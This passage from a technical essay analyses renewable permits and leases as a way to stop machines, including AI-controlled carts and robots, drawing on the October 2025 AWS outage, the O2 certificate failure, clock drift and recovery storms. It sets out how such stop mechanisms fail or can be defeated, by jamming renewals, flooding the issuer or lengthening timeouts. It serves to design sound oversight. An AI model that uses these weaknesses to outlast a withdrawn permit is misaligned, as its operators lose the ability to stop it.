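where M is the set of conditions in which the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. This resembles the rule for the cart and the wall, under which the AI could keep control only while the backup could still bring the cart to rest.

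In one example, the automated system can drive on a certain highway in dry weather. Another onboard system can stop the car safely there in rain, so a remote driver may take over when it rains. Neither system can handle snow. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter, however good the network is.

The test makes the connection much less critical, because a car that loses its link has to interrupt the trip but can still stop safely. It also removes much of the appeal of remote driving. Companies often propose remote drivers for situations the software can't handle, but the test still requires software that can stop the car safely in those situations. Brettin and colleagues accept that such a system would count as Level 4. It may be easier to build than one that drives, since stopping is a narrower task, but they haven't built or tested one.

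German rules from 2025 require remotely driven vehicles to be able to perform a minimal risk maneuver but leave the design open. A British guide, BSI Flex 1886, requires some onboard self-driving ability for this maneuver and warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

### One rule for every road, or several

The simplest rule is to stop at once, wherever the car is. It needs little more than brakes, engineers can test it thoroughly, and it would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise case. A rule that depends on location can keep stopped cars out of live lanes, but it needs working sensors and accurate information about the surroundings.

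A rough calculation helps to compare the two. Let r be the chance per minute that a stopped car leads to serious harm, t the number of minutes until it can be cleared, and q the chance of serious harm from moving it. Moving is better if

r × t > q

The figures below are invented, with t set at 30 minutes.

| Situation | Risk of staying (r × t) | Risk of moving (q) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
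| Highway lane, sensors working | 0.3% | 0.05% | Move to the shoulder |
| Quiet street, sensors working | 0.003% | 0.05% | Stay |
| Highway lane, after hitting something unidentified | 0.3% | 10% | Stay, and warn traffic |

The first and last rows have the same location but opposite answers, so a rule based on location alone would repeat Cruise's mistake. After any collision, a car should stay still until something other than the software that classified the impact, such as a person or a separate sensor under the car, has confirmed that nobody is beneath it.

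If a car hasn't been in a collision and its sensors still work, it should leave the traffic lane before it waits for help. A lost link alone is not a reason to stop in the lane. The car should stop immediately only as a last resort, when it can no longer steer or detect what is around it. A car in that condition can't meet the Chinese standard's aim of reaching a safe area.

The waiting time, t, is also much longer when many cars stop together. A designer who assumes that help arrives in five minutes may reasonably let a car wait in a city lane, but in a blackout the same car could be there for an hour. If ambulances need the lane, r rises too. The fleet's operator can reduce both t and r by sending cars to separate parking places when a blackout begins or the network starts to fail, while the cars can still drive and receive instructions.

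## When renewals fail across a whole system

Renewable permits make every machine in a fleet depend on the issuer. If the issuer fails for longer than a permit lasts, every machine stops, although nobody decided to stop any of them.

A shorter outage may stop only part of the fleet. Suppose a warehouse's carts have 30-second permits and renew them every ten seconds, at evenly staggered times. When the issuer fails, the carts have between 20 and 30 seconds left. If they can all renew as soon as the issuer returns, a 19-second outage stops none of them, a 25-second outage stops half, and a 30-second outage stops them all. Many short outages can therefore stop nothing before a slightly longer one halts the whole fleet.

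### The AWS lease collapse of October 2025

The outage that left Eight Sleep's beds stuck was also a large failure of leases. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, the outage began when the network address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, were left empty. One program had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but it then ran so slowly that it overwrote an even newer list. A clean-up process deleted the outdated list, which removed every address. Kleppmann's frozen leaseholder also acted on a check that had gone out of date during a delay.

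EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through leases. To keep a lease, a management system has to complete a check with the server every few minutes, and that check depends on DynamoDB. The times below are Pacific time on the night of October 19 to 20.

- **11:48 PM:** The checks begin to fail. Over the next two and a half hours, leases gradually run out.
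- **2:25 AM:** DynamoDB returns. The management system tries to set up new leases, but there are so many servers that its attempts time out before it can complete them. Each failure adds another attempt to the queue.
- **4:14 AM:** After trying several other remedies, engineers limit incoming work and restart some of the management computers, which empties their queues.
- **5:28 AM:** Every server has a lease again, three hours after the database came back.

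AWS had no established procedure for this situation and has since said it will add tests of the recovery process. After AWS restored the leases, a backlog of network settings for new machines took until 10:36 AM to clear, and engineers removed the last limits on requests at 1:50 PM.

Virtual machines already running carried on throughout, because an expired lease blocked only changes of state, such as starting a new machine. A robot fleet could work the same way, with an expired permit blocking new jobs while each robot finishes its current one. This would greatly reduce the disruption, but the permit couldn't stop a robot whose current job is the problem.

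Expired credentials did more damage in Redshift, a data-analysis service. When a computer's credentials expired, automatic software tried to replace it with a new virtual machine. EC2 couldn't start one, so the customer's system got stuck partway through the replacement and couldn't answer queries. AWS restored the last of these systems at 4:05 AM on October 21, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB returned. Waiting for new credentials would have been better than replacing working computers.

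### Why a working issuer may never catch up

Suppose an outage has lasted long enough for all N permits to lapse. When the issuer returns, every holder asks for a new permit at once. If the issuer can grant r permits a second, the last holder waits N/r seconds. A careful holder counts its permit's term, T, from the moment it sent the request, as the cart did earlier. Recovery therefore stalls when

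N/r > T

because permits reach the back of the queue after they have expired.

For example, 6,000 robots might have 30-second permits that they renew every ten seconds. A routine renewal takes the issuer 1 millisecond, so the issuer is busy 60 percent of the time in normal operation. Once a permit has lapsed, the issuer must check the robot's position and condition before granting a new one, which takes 10 milliseconds. If all 6,000 permits lapse, the issuer can replace only 100 a second, and the queue takes 60 seconds to clear.

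Robots near the front of the queue receive usable permits. Their renewal requests then join the back of the queue, which is almost a minute long, and their permits expire before the issuer reaches those requests. Robots in the second half of the queue receive permits that have already expired, so they must request new ones. Half a minute after the issuer comes back, it is working at full speed, but no robot has a valid permit.

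Three changes can prevent this:

- **Random spacing.** Each robot waits a random time before its first request. Spreading the requests over 60 seconds would match the issuer's speed but leave it no time for renewals. Spreading them over 150 seconds leaves enough time for both.
- **Admission limits.** The issuer accepts only as many requests as it can finish promptly, tells the other robots to try later, and serves renewals first. Robots that have a permit then keep it. As renewals take up more of the issuer's time, the rate of new permits falls from 100 a second to 40.
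- **Longer first terms.** The first permit after an outage lasts 120 seconds, so even the last robot in the queue receives one with a minute left.

| Change | Time until all 6,000 robots have permits | Longest time a withdrawn permit can last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 30 s |
| Random spacing over 150 s | 150 s | 30 s |
| Admission limits, renewals first | 92 s | 30 s |
| First permit of 120 s | 60 s | 120 s |

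The longer first term gives the fastest recovery, but it is the only one of the three options that delays a deliberate stop. Admission limits are usually the better choice.

Simulated ordinary servers can get stuck in the same way. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) modeled a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients that get no reply within 9 seconds try again, up to three times. After a 200-second burst at 20 requests a second, the load returned to normal, but the queue was still full 600 seconds later. With about 90 requests waiting, each reply takes longer than 9 seconds, so the server spends its time on requests that clients have already resent. Limiting new requests to 8 a second let the server recover quickly.

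Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that turning requests away treats the symptom rather than the cause, which in their model of a similar storm of requests is the order and timing of the work. The storm ends if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It also ends if the system serves first requests before repeats, which avoids the extra waiting. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 self-sustaining failures at 11 organizations, in which repeated requests kept more than half going. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were self-sustaining.

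A storm can also spread to holders that the original fault did not affect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure, which Darrow (2015) covered at the time. The database's storage servers regularly checked with a central service to confirm which data they were responsible for. A server that received no reply in time stopped accepting customers' requests and retried the check.

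At 2:19 AM on September 20, a brief network fault made many servers request their lists of data from the central service at once. The lists had grown over the previous months, and the service was already taking nearly the maximum allowed time to send the largest ones. It now exceeded that limit, the servers repeated their requests, and routine checks by healthy servers began to time out too. By 2:37 AM, about 55 percent of customers' requests were failing. Engineers tried to add capacity, but the service was too busy to process their administrative commands. They had to pause all requests to the service at 5:06 AM before they could expand it, and error rates didn't return to near normal until 7:10 AM.

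A permit issuer needs a separate channel for its operators. Otherwise, a supervisor's order to withdraw a permit could wait in the same queue as thousands of renewal requests.

### Health checks that stop healthy machines

A missed heartbeat can mean that a machine is overloaded. If stopping it shifts its work to other machines, they may become overloaded and miss their heartbeats too.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident of this kind at an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Some servers crashed, which put more load on the rest. The overloaded servers missed heartbeats, so the management software put them to sleep and ordered idle servers to wake up. Servers went to sleep almost instantly but took much longer to wake up. By the time the idle servers were ready, too few others were running, so the newly woken ones were overloaded too. The cycle continued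 even after the crashed servers had recovered.

Their solution is to wake the replacement first and delay putting the old server to sleep. The delay has to be longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout, so more than 70 seconds for a 60-second wake-up and a 10-second timeout. They proved that this ends the cycle in a simplified model but do not report a trial on the platform itself.

The 70-second delay is appropriate when a server is probably just slow. It would also apply when an operator wants to stop the server, so a deliberate stop needs a separate command that takes effect immediately.

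Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, had a simpler version of this problem. Its *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) explains that a faulty network change disconnected the computers that track the layout of its databases. A health check then failed and shut down every job that used a database, and the jobs couldn't restart without those computers. The issuing service was down for 45 minutes in both data centers. The jobs should have kept running with the last known layout, which was still correct.

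### One certificate, 25 million customers

A certificate with a fixed end date and no renewal process will fail at a predictable time. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes such a case. At 4:30 AM on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that the equipment maker Ericsson had supplied to the mobile operator O2. The software failed, which disrupted service for O2's 25 million direct customers for almost 23 hours.

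Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into the software, so every copy had the same expiry date and O2 couldn't simply install a new certificate. Finding a fix took about 12 hours. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the fault affected people in more than 11 countries, including Japan.

O2 restored service in stages and restricted some calls and texts to avoid overloading the network, which was a form of admission limit. Ofcom found no breach of the rules. O2 had tested the software before accepting it, but nobody had told the company about the certificate, and its tests weren't designed to find this kind of error. Running the software with its clock set several years ahead would probably have revealed the error.

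In *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, Limoncelli (2018) objects to treating the expired certificate as the single cause. He lists other factors, such as a lack of monitoring and renewals so rare that nobody is good at them. He says more frequent renewals could make failures less likely, because people would either practice the process or automate it.

### Web certificates that last 47 days

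Web certificates will need to be renewed more often because certificate issuers and browser makers voted in 2025 to cut their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*). Nobody voted against the change, although five issuers abstained. The limit falls to 200 days on March 15, 2026 (DigiCert, *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*), then to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme).

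The ballot's main argument for expiry over revocation resembles the case for leases. A browser relies on another service to learn that an issuer has revoked a certificate, and that service may be slow, unreachable or out of date. Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The drawback is that a site has to renew about eight times as often, which is practical only with automatic renewal.

Automatic renewal can fail when lifetimes change. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* warns about software that renews every 60 days, which would leave a 45-day certificate expired for 15 days. webhosting.today (2026) describes software that renews 30 days before expiry, which is only 15 days into the life of a 45-day certificate. The software may treat such an early renewal as an error and skip it without alerting anyone. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two thirds of the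 way through a certificate's life and monitoring for missed renewals.

If a holder follows that advice, the last third of the lifetime is the margin for an outage at the issuer. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt deliberately stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some of its intermediate certificates broke industry rules, according to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). The halt lasted just under two and a half hours, based on the times in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*. The table compares the length of the halt with several lifetimes.

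| Lifetime | Time left when renewal is due | Can a 2.5-hour halt cause an expiry? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | No |
| 45 days | 15 days | No |
| 6 days | 2 days | No |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes, for every holder |
| 5 minutes | 100 seconds | Yes, for every holder |

The web's shorter certificates still leave plenty of time to repair an issuer, but five-minute tokens for software agents need an issuer that almost never stops.

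Many certificates can also come due for renewal at the same time. In Gable's *RFC 9773*, an internet standard, the issuer suggests a renewal window and each holder picks a random time within it. The issuer can also move the window earlier in an emergency. If it has to revoke certificates within 24 hours, for example, it might spend 12 hours investigating, then allow 6 hours for holders to learn of the new window and another 6 for them to renew.

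### Wrong clocks

Many tokens and certificates contain an expiry time, so the computer that checks them needs to know the correct time. If a site's time server jumps an hour ahead, every 15-minute token appears to have expired. Renewal doesn't help, because new tokens from an issuer with the correct time look expired too. If the server jumps an hour back, a token can last an hour too long. A shared time server is therefore a second point of failure for the whole fleet, even when the issuer is working.

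Small clock errors also build up. Deochake says an ordinary quartz clock drifts by 1.7 seconds a day. If a service's clock gained time at that rate without correction, after about 18 days the service would begin to refuse all heartbeat-bound credentials with a 30-second freshness window. Deochake argues that sudden clock corrections usually jump forward, so they are more likely to refuse valid agents than to extend the authority of stopped ones, which protects security but can interrupt the system.

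For computers with no reliable time source, Deochake tested numbered heartbeats. The service accepts a heartbeat only if its number exceeds the last one's by no more than a fixed amount. This worked when a clock was 45 seconds off. But a sub-agent could save unused heartbeats and present them much later, so the service also needs a timer that measures how long it has gone without a new heartbeat.

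A wrong clock can block renewal. Gable notes that an issuer may set a renewal window in the past to make holders renew immediately, but a holder with a slow clock may treat the window as still in the future and wait. In a worse case, a device whose clock battery has died starts up with a date years in the past and rejects every certificate as not yet valid, including the one from the server that could correct its clock.

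### Jamming and flooding

Anyone who can block renewals can stop the machine, without a password or a stolen key. A radio jammer outside the warehouse could halt every cart within range in about 30 seconds. If staff have to restart each cart by hand, recovery could take an hour of work.

When renewals stop arriving, neither the machine nor a service that checks heartbeat-bound credentials can detect whether the cause is an attack or a decision to stop the machine. Deochake's security analysis doesn't cover attacks that block or flood the network.

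An attacker can flood the issuer with little traffic. The issuer for the 6,000 robots has 40 percent of its time free, and each request for a new permit takes 10 milliseconds. Just over 40 false requests a second use up the spare time, and the queue begins to grow. If the issuer first checks each request's signature, which might take a tenth of a millisecond, the attacker needs about 4,000 a second. An admission limit that serves existing holders first also helps, because their renewals no longer wait behind false requests.

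If machines kept running when renewals stopped, a jammer could keep a dangerous machine going by blocking the order to stop. For a warehouse cart, an unwanted halt is the lesser harm. The choice is harder for a walking robot or a drone, because the attacker also chooses when the permit lapses, perhaps while the drone is over a road. The machine's response to expiry has to be safe even at the worst moment of its work.

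Longer permits give staff more time to find the jammer, as with the chip licenses described earlier, but an operator who wanted to withdraw a permit during the attack would also have to wait longer for it to expire.

### What each remedy adds to the residual window

While a machine is cut off, it can't distinguish a failed issuer from a withdrawn permit. Any rule that lets it keep working through an outage therefore lets it work for just as long after a withdrawal. The only remedies that avoid this make renewals less likely to fail or make the stop less disruptive.

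Grace periods let a holder continue after expiry, so they add their full length to the residual window. In Deochake's scheme, a grace period of three heartbeats, or 30 seconds, raises the limit on that window from 40 seconds to 70.

Chubby, a Google service that grants leases to other programs, uses a safer kind of grace period. A program that loses contact with Chubby's main server stops sending new requests, clears its stored data and waits for a replacement server, according to University of Washington course slides. If one appears in time, the program continues where it left off. The wait lasts 45 seconds, according to study notes by devmahmud. Because the program pauses during the wait, the grace period can avoid a full restart without extending the program's authority. A cart could similarly brake when its permit expires, keep its current job in memory and resume if a renewal arrives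 within 45 seconds, provided a barrier or sensor protects anyone who approaches it.

**Several issuers** help if they fail independently. During Let's Encrypt's halt in May 2026, Cloudflare's customers could still use certificates from other issuers, such as Google's, according to IsDown's *Certificate Issuance through Let's Encrypt unavailable* (2026). But Let's Encrypt's two data centers had failed together in December. Running three separate copies of the address software did not prevent the AWS fault either, because all three updated the same records.

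If a single issuer can renew the permit, a withdrawal also has to reach every issuer. Otherwise, an issuer that has lost contact with the supervisor but not with the cart could keep renewing a withdrawn permit indefinitely. With three issuers, a designer can require the cart to get approval from any two for each renewal. The cart can then keep running if one issuer fails, and the supervisor can stop the cart by reaching any two issuers.

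After the 2015 failure, AWS planned instead to split the central service into many parts, each responsible for some of the servers. With 20 equal parts, the failure of one would stop 5 percent of the fleet. Splitting the service wouldn't help the machines in that 5 percent, but it would leave the residual window unchanged and make any storm much smaller.

**Local renewal** puts a small permit issuer near the machines. Chubby has intermediate computers that renew leases for groups of programs, so the main server handles one holder instead of hundreds. A warehouse computer could hold a ten-minute permit from headquarters, renew it every two minutes and grant its carts 30-second permits, none of which would outlast its own permit. A supervisor in the warehouse could then stop a cart within about 30 seconds. If the link to headquarters had failed, a decision made there could take up to ten minutes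 to have an effect.

The table applies these remedies to a cart with a 30-second permit that it renews every ten seconds. It leaves out braking time.

| Remedy | Outage the cart can always work through | Residual window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 s | 30 s |
| 60-second grace period, still working | 80 s | 90 s |
| 45-second grace period, paused | 20 s, then it resumes by itself after a short stop | 30 s |
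| Approval from two of three issuers | Any length, if only one issuer fails | 30 s, once the withdrawal reaches two issuers |
| Local renewal under a ten-minute permit | 8 minutes without headquarters | 30 s for a local decision, 10 minutes for one at headquarters |

Adding a second delivery path can also reduce wrongful refusals without changing the window. In Deochake's simulation, with 10 percent of heartbeats lost, sending each one by two independent routes cut wrongful refusals from 0.15 percent of requests to 0.01 percent. Two radios on the same frequencies wouldn't be independent, since one jammer could block both.

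Local renewal and a paused grace period work well together for most fleets on one site. People near the machines can still stop them quickly, and a short outage only pauses them. The permit's ten-minute window is far too long for headquarters to rely on it for urgent stops.

### Pressure to weaken the timer

Needless stops give people a reason to bypass a safeguard. If a fleet has 500 stops a year and only one is a response to a real hazard, a worker who assumes every stop is a false alarm will be right 499 times. The wear marks from flagsticks in the trains near Sydney suggest how common bypassing can become when a safety device is tiresome to use.

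Skilled engineers bypass safeguards too, sometimes for good reasons. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, ran health checks on new machines before their network settings had arrived. The checks kept failing and then passing, although the machines were healthy. Automatic software then took working capacity out of service, and some customers' remaining servers couldn't carry the load. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

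Switching off the safeguard was the right decision, because it was causing the harm, the engineers knew why, and they restored it the same day. AWS then planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks. A robot fleet couldn't safely limit emergency stops this way, because all the robots might really be in danger at once.

Lengthening a timeout is harder to judge. After the 2015 failure, AWS gave its central service more time to respond and made the storage servers send requests less often. This corrected an outdated setting, since the old limit no longer suited the larger lists, and AWS also added capacity and closer monitoring. But an operator can also lengthen a timeout after every nuisance trip, and nobody would notice the added delay until they needed to stop the machine. If a 30-second permit doubles in length after each of four such trips, it will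 last eight minutes, and a cart moving at 1.5 meters per second could travel 720 meters after someone decides to stop it.

Before lengthening a timeout, an engineer should recalculate the residual window and check that the machine stays safe for that long. A temporary bypass can work like a permit that covers one named safeguard, lasts one shift, and ends unless a responsible person renews it. The AI model must not be able to grant or renew the bypass.
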